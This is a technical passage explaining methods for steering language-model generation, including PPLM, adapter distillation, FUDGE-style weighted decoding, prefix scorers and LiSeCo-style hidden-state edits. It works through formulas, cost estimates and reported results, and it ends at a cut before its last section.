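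The repetition check uses Dist scores. Each score is the number of distinct single words, pairs or triples divided by the length of the text. The program averages the three scores and discards a passage if the average falls below a threshold. "Great great great great great" has one distinct word, one distinct pair and one distinct triple in five words, so its average is 0.2, far below the thresholds of 0.85 and 0.9 used in the experiments. Ranking needs no gradient and also works with an unmodified language model, so Dathathri and colleagues tested it separately.

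### Settings

The supplement to the paper lists different settings for each kind of attribute model:

| Setting | Word lists | Sentiment classifier | Toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per token | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Step size $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Normalisation exponent $\gamma$ | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| KL weight $\lambda$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fusion exponent $\eta$ | 0.9 (religion 0.8) | 0.95 | 0.9 |
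| Part of the cache changed | last 5 tokens | all | all |
| Passages generated per batch | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Minimum average Dist score | 0.85 | 0.9 | none |

The right step size $\alpha$ depends on the opening as well as the attribute. For odd combinations, such as "The pizza" with religion, Dathathri and colleagues had to double or triple $\alpha$. One resulting passage described the pizza as "a symbol of love, and love of God". But for "The potato" with science, a step size of 0.03 already made some passages repeat endlessly.

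Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens greatly reduced this repetition. In the code, the changed cache entries remain after the updates stop, which helps explain why the topic can persist. Dathathri and colleagues also recommend reducing the step size, increasing the KL weight or lowering the fusion exponent when text is repetitive.

Madotto and colleagues varied the step size and the number of updates together when they applied PPLM to DialoGPT. The model tended to give positive replies, so its replies stayed positive when the steps were small and the updates few. Negative replies required larger steps or more updates, and a narrower range of settings produced fluent negative replies than fluent positive ones. Beyond a certain combination of step size and number of updates, both positive and negative replies lost their fluency.

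PPLM's results can depend heavily on tuning. *PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), an independent attempt to reproduce the method, steered text generated from the prompt "The potato" towards military topics, first with the default settings and then with tuned ones.

### The cost of one token

The number of passes per token gives a rough idea of how much computation PPLM adds. Unmodified GPT-2 needs one forward pass when it uses its cache. In Uber AI's code, PPLM with a word list and three updates needs five forward and three backward passes: one unmodified forward pass, one forward and one backward pass for each update, and one final forward pass.

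With a classifier, each update needs an extra forward pass for the soft token, so ten updates bring the total to 22 forward and 10 backward passes. Each backward pass goes back through two forward passes, one for the soft token and one for the current token. If going back through a forward pass takes about as long as the pass itself, generating a token takes about as long as 42 forward passes with a classifier and 8 with a word list.

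Yang and colleagues found that PPLM took 60.55 seconds to generate 50 tokens, about 44 times as long as GPT-2's 1.39 seconds. This ratio is close to the estimate for a classifier partly by luck, because the code's first forward pass covers the whole text instead of one token, and every update copies gradients from the GPU to the CPU and back.

Ranking adds more computation. For sentiment, the program generated ten passages for every one it kept. At 50 tokens per passage, each one kept required 11,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes, although a graphics processor can work on several passages at once. Stopping the updates early saves no time in this code, which still computes the gradients and then multiplies them by a step size of zero.

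### Distilling steered text into adapters

PPLM's slowness is tolerable for writing stories offline, but not for a chatbot that has to reply within seconds. Madotto and colleagues therefore used PPLM only to generate training data, consisting of replies with the desired attribute. They then trained a small addition to DialoGPT to produce similar replies directly, a form of distillation.

The addition is a residual adapter, a small network placed after each transformer layer. For a hidden state $h$ it computes

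$$\mathrm{Adapter}(h) = h + \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{LN}(h)\, W^E\bigr)\, W^D$$

$\mathrm{LN}$ normalises the hidden state, $W^E$ compresses it to a shorter vector, $\mathrm{ReLU}$ sets negative entries to zero, and $W^D$ expands the result back to the original length. The adapter then adds this result to the hidden state. DialoGPT's own weights stay fixed. Each attribute has its own set of adapters, which adds less than 1.5 per cent to the number of parameters. DialoGPT has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, so compressing each hidden state to 100 numbers would add about 4.9 million parameters, or 1.4 per cent.

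Madotto and colleagues cut 100 conversations into 1,100 openings, set aside a fifth of the openings for testing, and used PPLM to generate replies to the rest. They then trained the adapters on these replies with ordinary next-token prediction, so generation afterwards needs neither a classifier nor a backward pass.

| | DialoGPT | PPLM | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies the steering classifier accepted (%) | – | 73.3 | 96.5 |
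| Average score from separate classifiers (%) | – | 49.5 | 70.0 |
| Perplexity | 39.6 | 45.9 | 41.6 |
| Distinct words (Dist-1) | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The adapters controlled the attribute better than PPLM, which had produced their training data. Human judges agreed and found no significant difference in how human the replies sounded. Selection is one likely reason for the better control. If Madotto and colleagues also kept only the best of ten candidates for the training data, the adapters learned from PPLM's best outputs. At test time, the adapters' own replies were also selected from ten candidates.

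However, the adapters made replies less varied by relying on a narrow vocabulary, with words such as "horrible" and "terrible" for negative replies and "beautiful" and "wonderful" for positive ones. The replies could also sound abrupt in conversations that left less room for a change of tone.

Madotto and colleagues report 0.123 seconds per token for the adapters and 148.5 for PPLM, about 1,200 times as long. The first figure is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' timing for PPLM, which works out to 1.2 seconds per token. Different hardware and settings can explain some of the gap. The larger figure may also cover all ten candidates, or more than one token.

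Adapters lack much of the flexibility that made PPLM attractive. Each new attribute requires new data and more training, and the steering strength is largely fixed once training ends. Adapters make the most sense for an attribute that a system will need many times.

### Replacing backpropagation with a regression model

Yang and colleagues kept the idea of editing the cache but changed how often the edits happen and how the program computes them. The slower of their two versions, PiLM-RL, uses reinforcement learning. Before writing the next ten tokens, it samples 100 possible continuations of that length. An external tool gives each continuation $\tau_i$ a reward $R(\tau_i)$, and the program changes the cache to make the well-rewarded ones more likely:

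$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i)\, \nabla_h \log p(\tau_i)$$

Here $h$ is the cache and $N = 100$. The gradient passes through the language model's probabilities but not through the tool, so the tool can be any program that scores text. For example, a sentiment classifier trained for a different language model works, and no soft token is needed. This is essentially the REINFORCE approach that Dathathri and colleagues had decided against.

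The sentiment reward is the classifier's probability minus 0.05 times the perplexity. A continuation with a perplexity of 10 therefore loses 0.5, while the classifier can add at most 1. This reward gives fluency much more weight than PPLM's objective does, where the KL term has a weight of 0.01.

PiLM-RL generated 50 tokens in 21.39 seconds, about a third of PPLM's time. In the sentiment experiments, it made two updates for every ten tokens, whereas PPLM makes ten for every token. PiLM-RL's sampling still takes a lot of computation and memory, because the two updates involve 2,000 sampled tokens for every ten it keeps.

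The faster version replaces the updates with a regression model called the Controller. While PiLM-RL runs, the program saves pairs of caches from before and after the update. A network with two fully connected layers then learns to predict the edited cache $\tilde h$ from the original $h$ by minimising the squared error:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \bigl(\tilde h - \mathrm{Controller}_\theta(h)\bigr)^2$$

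During generation, the Controller supplies the edit directly, without sampling continuations or computing gradients. Generating 50 tokens took 2.2 seconds, about 1.6 times as long as with unmodified GPT-2.

A separate classifier judged 93 per cent of the Controller's positive passages and 98 per cent of its negative ones to have the right sentiment. The figures were 99 and 97 per cent for PiLM-RL, and 79 and 58 per cent for PPLM. The Controller scored 87 and 98 per cent on openings from the topic experiments, which were not in its training data. This suggests that much of the edit for a given sentiment is similar from text to text, because otherwise a small network could hardly predict it.

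Human judges saw much smaller differences. They preferred PiLM-RL to PPLM in 34 per cent of comparisons and PPLM in 33 per cent. They preferred the Controller to PPLM by a wider margin, 42 to 32 per cent. The classifiers' scores probably exaggerate the improvement.

Yang and colleagues also varied how many tokens ahead PiLM-RL looked. When it looked one token ahead, every passage had the right sentiment, but the perplexity was 124.8. When it looked five tokens ahead, 95 per cent of passages had the right sentiment, and the perplexity fell to 12.9. Looking one token ahead, as PPLM does, may therefore be a poor way to choose an edit. But when PiLM-RL looks five tokens ahead, it also edits the cache only once every five tokens, so the improvement in fluency may come largely from editing less often.

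The approach was less reliable on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. PiLM-RL reached 95 per cent for positive sentiment and 88 per cent for negative. The Controller reached 91 per cent for positive sentiment but only 53 per cent for negative, compared with 43 per cent for the unmodified model. The chat version of Llama 2 reached 97 and 95 per cent when Yang and colleagues just asked it for the sentiment they wanted. Cache editing therefore has little room to improve on a model trained to follow instructions when the attribute is easy to put into words.

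## Using classifier scores to reweight the next token

Weighted decoding multiplies each candidate token's probability by a classifier's score for the text with that token added, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. It does not change the language model's activations or require gradients.

### The rule for one token

Bayes' rule applies to a single token in the same way as to a whole text. For a prefix $x_{<i}$ and a candidate $x_i$,

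$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\; p(a \mid x_{\le i})}{p(a \mid x_{<i})} \propto p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\; p(a \mid x_{\le i})$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it.

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the classifier gives the attribute a probability of 0.1 after the first, 0.5 after the second and 0.9 after the third. The products are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.18. Dividing them by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47, so the least likely token becomes the most likely. The sum is also the missing denominator, which means that 38 per cent of the texts the unmodified model would write from this prefix would have the attribute.

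The product of the rule's probabilities over a whole text is $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)/p(a) = p(x \mid a)$, because each denominator after the first cancels the previous token's score. With perfect scores, weighted decoding would therefore sample exactly from the model's distribution over texts that have the attribute, without discarding attempts as rejection sampling does.

Raising the scores to a power adjusts the steering strength. Squaring them in the example gives (0.02, 0.31, 0.67).

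### Training on unfinished text

The score $p(a \mid x_{\le i})$ is the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute. It is an average over all the ways in which the language model might continue:

$$p(a \mid x_{\le i}) = \sum_{x_{>i}} p(x_{>i} \mid x_{\le i})\; p(a \mid x)$$

A classifier trained on complete texts instead estimates whether the prefix already has the attribute. In a rhyming couplet, for example, the second line doesn't rhyme until its last word, so a classifier that checks for a rhyme would give every earlier word the same low score and provide no guidance. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which covers controlling the difficulty of a chatbot's language, rules out off-the-shelf classifiers for this reason.

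Sampling many continuations for every candidate would be slow. The usual solution is to turn each labelled text of $n$ tokens into $n$ training examples, one per prefix, and give them all the label of the finished text. "The food arrived cold, but" is then labelled positive if the full review is positive. A label may look wrong for its prefix, but from many such examples the classifier learns how often texts that begin that way are positive. If 100 training texts begin with the same words and 70 of them are positive, the classifier minimises cross-entropy on that prefix by outputting 0.7. Long prefixes rarely occur twice, so the classifier has to generalise from similar ones.

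*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this result for squared error. If the training texts are sampled from the language model, training on final labels gives the same gradient on average as training on the true expected values. A classifier trained on film reviews doesn't meet this condition, because it learns how reviewers finish their sentences, and the formula above depends on how the language model would finish them.

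### FUDGE

*FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) introduced this way of training for weighted decoding. At each step, the program appends each of the language model's 200 most probable tokens to the text and runs a predictor on the result. It adds the predictor's log-probability to the token's logit and then samples.

FUDGE needs only the language model's output logits, not its hidden states. Its predictors are small recurrent networks that take the text as input and have their own word embeddings. The same predictor therefore works with any language model that splits text into the same tokens, including one available only through an API that returns logits.

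Yang and Klein tested the method on three tasks:

| | Unmodified model | Fine-tuned for control | PPLM | FUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplets that meet all the rules (%) | 0 | 21 | 0 | 44 |
| Held-out topical words per passage | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Formality of translations (0 to 1) | 0.41 | – | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Translation accuracy (BLEU) | 22.03 | – | 21.94 | 22.18 |

In the couplet task, GPT-2 medium received the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to add a rhyming line in iambic pentameter that ended a sentence. The training data, 10 million passages generated by GPT-2, contained practically no correct couplets, so Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence endings and added their log-probabilities. This treats the three properties as independent, but each one is common enough in the data to be learned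 separately.

Given a line of Shakespeare's ending in "fear", FUDGE completed the couplet with "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." The word "clear" would have fitted as the eighth syllable, but "pretty" moved it to the tenth, where the rhyme belongs. The constraints reduced fluency, raising perplexity from 44.3 to 70.9. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check only 45 per cent of the time, largely because it rejects loose rhymes and old pronunciations.

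PPLM, whose classifiers read hidden states, failed on this task. Yang and Klein gave it the same three-part design, with predictors on GPT-2's top layer, but the metre and rhyme predictors were very poor. Yang and Klein suspect that this information is hard to extract from that layer. A small classifier on hidden states depends on which features are easy to extract from them, whereas a predictor that reads the text can learn whatever features it needs.

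For topics, the predictor estimates whether a given word will appear later in the text. With a list of $N$ topic words, FUDGE adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(w_j \text{ appears later} \mid x_{\le i})$$

to each candidate's logit, with $\lambda = 4$, which corresponds to requiring four randomly chosen words from the list. The experiment covered seven topics and 420 passages. Human judges found 74 per cent of FUDGE's passages on topic and 45 per cent of PPLM's, with similar fluency. The difference in topical words was less certain ($p = 0.04$). FUDGE took 15 minutes for all the passages and PPLM a few hours.

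Looking ahead made a clear difference here. A baseline that added a constant to the logits of the listed words often repeated those words, and its passages contained an average of 0.14 held-out topical words, fewer than the unmodified model produced. FUDGE's passage about space introduced "a mysterious ship" before mentioning "Earth", although "ship" was not on the list. Doubling $\lambda$ to 8 raised the number of topical words from 0.59 to 0.76 and perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5.

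The third task was to translate informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. The gains were small, and FUDGE often changed only punctuation or capital letters, but it preserved the meaning. A second model that rewrote the finished translations in a formal style raised their formality to 0.97 but cut their BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, to 9.63.

### Prefix scorers for rewards

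Mudgal and colleagues extended the approach from attributes to any reward $r$ for a finished response, such as its length or a rating of its helpfulness. Their prefix scorer $V$ estimates the reward that a response will receive on average if the unmodified model completes it. The program then samples from

$$\pi(v \mid x_{<i}) \propto p(v \mid x_{<i})\; e^{\lambda V(x_{<i},\, v)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the steering strength. They prove that, at each token, this distribution gives the best compromise between expected reward and KL divergence from the unmodified model.

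If the reward is $\log p(a \mid x)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the formula resembles the token-level Bayes' rule, but $V$ averages the logarithm of the attribute's probability over possible endings, while Bayes' rule averages the probability itself. Suppose a prefix has two equally likely endings, one with an attribute probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.01. Bayes' rule gives the prefix a weight of 0.5, while $e^V$ is only about 0.1. The reward version therefore avoids risky prefixes like this one more strongly.

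Mudgal and colleagues trained one scorer with final labels, as in FUDGE, and another with a method they call CD-Q. In CD-Q, the target for an unfinished response is the average of the scorer's own predictions for the possible next tokens, weighted by the language model's probabilities. Only finished responses use the actual reward. This averaging removes some of the randomness in how a particular response ended. When they used both scorers to predict the length of complete responses, CD-Q's predictions were much less noisy than the other scorer's.

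The prefix scorer is a separate model and does not use the generator's hidden states. In these experiments it was a fine-tuned copy of PaLM 2-XXS, the small Google model that also generated the text. Running a second model of the same size takes a lot of compute, but the same scorer also worked with two other PaLM 2 models without further training. A classifier on hidden states would normally need retraining for each new model, because another model's hidden states encode information in different directions and may have a different length.

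### Director and the cost of scoring many candidates

If a classifier reads the hidden state after a candidate token, the language model must process that token before the classifier can score it. A shortlist of 200 candidates then requires 200 one-token passes, although the program can run them as a batch. A classifier that is a separate transformer also has to process each candidate. Scoring every candidate from the prefix's hidden state takes much less computation, because the language model has already computed that state.

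Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, did this by adding a second output layer to the language model. The new layer reads the same final hidden state $h$ as the ordinary one, but returns an attribute probability for every token instead of a logit:

$$p(a \mid x_{<i}, v) = \sigma(u_v \cdot h)$$

Each token $v$ has its own weight vector $u_v$, so one matrix multiplication scores the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2 medium, these vectors would add about 51 million weights, compared with about a thousand per class in PPLM's classifier. Most of these weights receive little training, because a labelled text has only one next token at each position and only that token's score has a label. Pulling the other scores towards 0.5 during training usually improved the results.

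Director is not steering in the strict sense, because it trains the shared weights on language modelling and classification together. Arora and colleagues also tested a version that froze the language model and trained only the new layer. They used chatbots with 400 million parameters, gave them toxic comments or conversations that invited contradictions, and checked the replies with separate classifiers:

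| | Safe replies (%) | Seconds per reply | Replies without contradictions (%) | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chatbot | 60.7 | 0.23 | 77.0 | 0.20 |
| FUDGE | 62.8 | 1.99 | 88.0 | 7.35 |
| Director, frozen language model | 77.5 | 0.52 | 91.4 | 0.24 |
| Director | 90.3 | 0.32 | 92.1 | 0.19 |

The comparison puts FUDGE at a disadvantage. Its predictor here was a transformer with 300 million parameters, much larger than Yang and Klein's recurrent networks, and it scored only the ten most probable tokens. The timings are also rough, since freezing the weights should not slow generation. Even so, sharing a model saves a lot of time. Human evaluators supported the safety result, rating 107 of 150 Director replies safe, compared with 54 for the unmodified chatbot.

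Freezing the language model reduced the improvement in safety by over 40 per cent but had little effect on the improvement in contradictions. Arora and colleagues attributed this reduction to a weaker classifier. However, training the shared weights instead slightly raised the language model's perplexity in some experiments.

A later design, DASC, uses fewer parameters. According to *ECO Decoding* (2025), each token has an embedding for its attribute-related meaning, and small linear layers project these embeddings into a shared space for scoring.

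### Newer scorers on frozen models

Newer methods keep the language model frozen and read its hidden states with small classifiers. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, run each candidate through the model and apply a linear classifier to the resulting hidden state. Their method, SASA, calculates the classifier's weights directly from about 2 million labelled comments:

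$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

Here $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ is the difference between the mean hidden states of non-toxic and toxic comments, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states within each class. A candidate's margin is its distance from the boundary between the classes. A softmax turns the margins into shares $\pi_m(v)$, and the program multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\beta \pi_m(v)}$.

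SASA learns from complete comments, so it measures how toxic the text already is, not how toxic it will become. This probably matters less for toxicity than for rhyme, because an insult is usually recognisable as soon as it appears.

Ko and colleagues compared SASA, which reads the model's own hidden states, with RAD, which scores candidates with a separate reward model. With Llama 2 7B, generation took 2.9 hours without steering, 3.1 with SASA and 5.6 with RAD, though they had not optimised the code. SASA used slightly more memory than RAD. They measured toxicity as the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt, averaged over the prompts. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the unmodified model scored 0.87, RAD 0.481 and SASA 0.426 at the highest strength, with nearly equal perplexity. On ordinary prompts, RAD offered the better trade-off, scoring 0.143 at a perplexity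 of 6.41, compared with 0.146 at 7.34 for SASA.

*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra pass for each candidate. Its probe takes the prefix's hidden state at a middle layer and the candidate's embedding, so it can tell candidates apart without a separate weight vector for each. It predicts how much the candidate's log-probability would fall if the feed-forward parts of certain middle layers were switched off. Those layers contribute most to factual answers, but very large falls are more common for invented facts. The method therefore penalises candidates with a very large predicted fall and gives a bonus to those with a moderate one.

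Generation took only 10 per cent longer, but the effect on accuracy was mixed. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.2 on FActScore, which tests individual claims in longer texts, up from 44.9 with beam search, a standard method that keeps several candidate texts at once. But its exact answers on TriviaQA fell from 53.6 to 39.8 per cent. Results for Mistral and Qwen models were all within 2.4 points of beam search.

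Steering towards some attributes may not require hidden states. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each token a fixed score based on how much more often it occurs in texts with the attribute than in other texts. At each step, the method adds a constant to the logits of the highest-scoring tokens on the shortlist. When Llama 3.1 8B used the method to rewrite texts for a given reading level, GPT-4o assigned 84.5 per cent of the results to the right level, compared with 39.0 per cent for GeDi, which reweights tokens with a second language model.

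A fixed table gives "good" the same score after "very" as after "not", so it can't capture anything that depends on context. It still works very well for reading level, which suggests that much of style control consists of choosing characteristic words. Studies of hidden-state scorers would be more convincing if they included such a table as a baseline.

### Where the scores fail

Reweighting can't choose a token outside the shortlist. When Yang and Klein scored 100, 200 and 400 candidates in the topic task, the number of topical words was 0.54, 0.59 and 0.61, so the second doubling helped less than the first. The problem is harder when no candidate on the list leads towards the attribute, because only the ratios between scores affect the result. If every candidate has a score of 0.01, rescaling restores the original probabilities, just as it would if every score were 0.99, and the program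 continues without reporting a problem.

The classifier must get the ratios between probabilities right, not just their order. If the true probability of the attribute is 0.1 after one candidate token and 0.2 after another, outputs of 0.50 and 0.55 favour the second by a factor of only 1.1 instead of two. Small errors also compound. Overweighting the chosen token by 5 per cent at each of 80 steps makes the whole passage about 50 times too likely.

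Early prefixes are especially hard to score because most of the text is still undecided and the candidates' true scores are close together. For a rare attribute, these scores are also close to zero, and the training data contain few positive examples to learn the differences from. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that estimates of the expected attribute probability can vary widely in such cases. It instead approximates the language model once with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model for which averaging over possible endings takes little computation.

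Hidden states could help here if they contained information about text the model has not yet generated. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) relies on such information instead of a separate predictor like FUDGE's. But *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that hidden states contain this information only for certain tasks. Its linear probes, when trained on ordinary text, found no sign of particular later tokens in hidden states. Early scores could still be useful, because an attribute such as sentiment may be easier to predict than an exact word.

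Finally, some attributes emerge so gradually that no single token changes their probability much. The token-level rule still holds, but if the true scores after two candidate tokens are 0.50 and 0.51, an error of 0.05 hides the difference. This may explain why token-by-token control did little for helpfulness and harmlessness in Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, although it worked well for response length. Even with two complete responses to compare, their scorers gave the higher score to the one people preferred only 63 per cent of the time.

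Scoring longer pieces of text worked better. In the blockwise version, the program samples several continuations of up to 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats. This substantially improved helpfulness and harmlessness, and larger blocks generally gave a better trade-off than smaller ones. For response length, choosing among 6 continuations per block did about as well as choosing the best of 50 complete responses, though the program still has to generate several times as much text as it keeps.

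## Editing hidden states directly with linear and non-linear classifiers

Weighted decoding steers generation without changing the hidden states. PPLM changes the activations, but each update requires a backward pass through the language model. Editing the hidden state at the layer the classifier takes as input avoids that backward pass, because the gradient only has to go through the classifier. If the classifier is linear, a formula can replace the gradient steps.

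### The gradient at the classifier's own layer

The gradient of a linear classifier's log-probability is $\bigl(1 - \sigma(w \cdot h + b)\bigr)\, w$. To steer away from the attribute, the program raises the log-probability that the attribute is absent, and the gradient becomes $-\sigma(w \cdot h + b)\, w$. In both cases, only the coefficient of $w$ depends on the text, so any series of gradient steps moves $h$ along a straight line.

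With $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $h = (1, 1)$, the classifier gives the attribute a probability of 0.999. Gradient steps of size 0.1 away from the attribute lower this to 0.989, 0.88, 0.46 and 0.21. The fourth step overshoots a target of 0.3, although the point that gives exactly 0.3 lies on the same line and can be found with one calculation.

PPLM is different because its edit happens earlier than the classifier's input. If the classifier reads layer $m$ and the program edits an earlier layer $l$, the chain rule gives

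$$\nabla_{h^l} \log p(a \mid h^m) = \bigl(1 - p(a \mid h^m)\bigr)\, J^{\top} w, \qquad J = \frac{\partial h^m}{\partial h^l}$$

The matrix $J$ describes how each entry of the later hidden state responds to each entry of the earlier one. It varies with the text and changes after every step, so repeated updates can achieve something that one long step can't.

### The smallest edit that meets a bound

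Suppose the attribute is unwanted and the classifier's probability must not exceed $p$. The task is to find the shortest vector $\delta$ for which $\sigma(w \cdot (h + \delta) + b) \le p$. The sigmoid always increases, so undoing it on both sides turns the bound into a linear condition:

$$w \cdot \delta \le \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - w \cdot h - b$$

Any $\delta$ is the sum of a multiple of $w$ and a part at right angles to $w$. The second part leaves $w \cdot \delta$ unchanged and only makes the edit longer, so the shortest edit has the form $\delta = c\,w$. Then $w \cdot \delta = c \lVert w \rVert^2$, and solving for $c$ gives

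$$\delta^* = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - w \cdot h - b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\; w$$

if the probability is above $p$, and $\delta^* = 0$ otherwise.

In the example with a bound of 0.3, $\ln(0.3/0.7)$ is $-0.847$, $w \cdot h$ is 7 and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 25. The multiplier is therefore $-0.314$ and the edit is about $(-0.94, -1.26)$. The new hidden state is about $(0.06, -0.26)$, and the classifier gives it a probability of exactly 0.3.

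The edit has a length of 1.57. A much stricter bound of 0.01 would require a length of 2.32, about 48% longer. But two edits of the same length can have very different effects on the next-token probabilities, so the shortest edit does not necessarily change the text least.

### LiSeCo: one probe per layer

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, built a steering method called LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control) on this formula. It trains a linear probe for each layer. At each steered layer, it computes the probe's score for the hidden state and, if the score is outside an allowed range, makes the smallest edit that brings it back into range. The range can have a lower limit as well as an upper one, so a user can aim for moderately negative text instead of the least negative text possible.

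Ideally, the program would choose the edits for all layers together, because an edit at layer 9 changes the input to layer 10 and may make a second edit unnecessary. This problem has no closed-form solution, and searching for a solution would require backpropagation at every token. Cheng and colleagues therefore compute each layer's edit separately. Each edit is the shortest for its own layer, but the combined length of the edits may be greater than necessary.

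They also solve the reverse problem of maximizing the score when the edit has a fixed maximum length. The solution always uses the full length along the probe direction, whatever the text. Adding a constant vector, the most common form of steering, is therefore optimal for a user who wants as much of the attribute as that maximum length allows, but not for one who wants to reach a given score without editing further.

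Cheng and colleagues trained the toxicity and sentiment probes on about 30,000 texts per attribute, scored by existing classifiers. Each probe learned to predict these scores from the last token's hidden state. They trained the language probes on 2,010 matching sentences in English and Spanish. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90 per cent accurate for toxicity, over 80 per cent for sentiment and nearly 100 per cent for language. Training took about two minutes per layer. Toxicity probes for Llama 3 8B remained reasonably accurate with only 250 training texts.

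### From activations to text

LiSeCo's formula guarantees that every edited hidden state gets a probe score within the allowed range. The experiments confirmed this for all three models and all three attributes, but this was mainly a test of whether the code implemented the formula correctly.

A guarantee about the text needs a much stronger assumption. For *every* possible hidden state, the probe at a given layer would have to return the same score that the attribute classifier would give to the output of the remaining layers. Limiting the probe's score would then limit the text's score too. Cheng and colleagues prove this, but they acknowledge that the assumption rarely holds. The probe would have to be right even on edited hidden states, which were not in its training data.

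Their comparison of different layers shows how wide the gap can be. They steered English text towards Spanish and recorded the average probability of Spanish according to a separate language classifier, with perplexity in brackets:

| Layers edited | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.44 (10.6) | 0.46 (10.2) | 0.47 (16.2) |
| Middle only | 0.78 (9.0) | 0.46 (11.1) | 0.57 (8.6) |
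| Last only | 0.40 (8.6) | 0.45 (10.6) | 0.42 (7.8) |
| Layer 8 onwards | 0.99 (11.0) | 0.92 (10.6) | 0.99 (11.8) |
| All | 0.99 (21.5) | 0.96 (10.4) | 0.98 (41.8) |

The probe's score was within its range in every row, but editing a single layer often had little effect on the language of the text. Gemma's results were almost identical for the first, middle and last layers, which suggests that none of these edits did much. Editing every layer worked, but it roughly doubled Llama's perplexity and more than tripled Mistral's compared with starting the edits at layer 8. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits to the first layers do more harm because those layers are still building the meaning of the input.

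### LiSeCo's results

For toxicity and sentiment, Cheng and colleagues prompted the models with the first ten words of texts from the training collections. They picked harmless openings, half of which the unsteered model had continued in a toxic or negative way. Lowering the upper limit steadily reduced the share of toxic and negative continuations, but even the strictest limit didn't eliminate them. Sentiment responded over a wider range than toxicity.

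LiSeCo reduced negativity about as well as Linear AcT, a method that maps the activations of unwanted text onto the distribution of wanted text. It did better than adding a fixed vector or prompting an instruction-tuned version of the same model. Perplexity stayed close to that of the unsteered model. LiSeCo left already harmless text almost unchanged, whereas the other methods still steered it.

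The toxicity and sentiment figures probably overstate somewhat how well steering controls the text. The classifiers that labelled the probes' training data also judged the steered text, so text that merely matched their quirks would count as a success. The choice of openings may also inflate the figures. Cheng and colleagues chose openings for which one sampled continuation had been toxic or negative, but a second unsteered sample would sometimes have been harmless. This effect should be small because their sampling settings allowed little variation.

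Whether the output is in Spanish is easier to verify. With edits from layer 8 onwards, the average probability of Spanish was 0.99 for Llama and Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. Llama and Mistral scored about the same on poems and European parliamentary proceedings. On computer code they still scored 0.89 and 0.93, partly because they wrote comments in Spanish. Gemma's average fell to 0.82 on poems, 0.61 on proceedings and 0.29 on code. It often wrote French or Portuguese instead, which a probe trained only on English and Spanish could easily mistake for Spanish.

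Gemma also tended to write several more words of English before switching. More generally, Cheng and colleagues noticed that LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted attribute. They recommend it for preventing an attribute from appearing rather than for removing one already there.

They call the added delay negligible but report no timings. The operation counts support this claim. For Llama 3 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, one edit takes roughly 16,000 additions and multiplications, while the layer itself takes over 400 million per token.

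### Inference-Time Intervention and MERA

Li and colleagues introduced Inference-Time Intervention, an important forerunner of LiSeCo, in 2023 to make models' answers more truthful. It trains logistic probes on the outputs of attention heads and uses them to find the heads that carry the most information about truthfulness. During generation, it adds a fixed vector to the output of each of these heads, so an activation that the probe already scores as truthful gets the same push as one that it scores as untruthful. Cheng and colleagues object that constant pushes like this often steer too much or too little.

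Hedström and colleagues addressed this problem in 2025 with Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA). *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) gives the optimisation at its core as

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat p(h + v) \le \alpha$$

where $\hat p$ is a probe's estimate of the unwanted property. This is the smallest-edit problem again, and the solution is zero whenever the estimate is already below $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ therefore makes the edits both rarer and smaller.

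In every case the same paper tested, MERA offered a better trade-off than Inference-Time Intervention between toxicity and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But the paper's own method, which adapts the strength of existing steering vectors, matched MERA on Gemma 2 2B and clearly beat it on two Qwen 2.5 models. Adjusting when and how strongly to steer seems to help regardless of the formula used.

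### When the direction depends on the text

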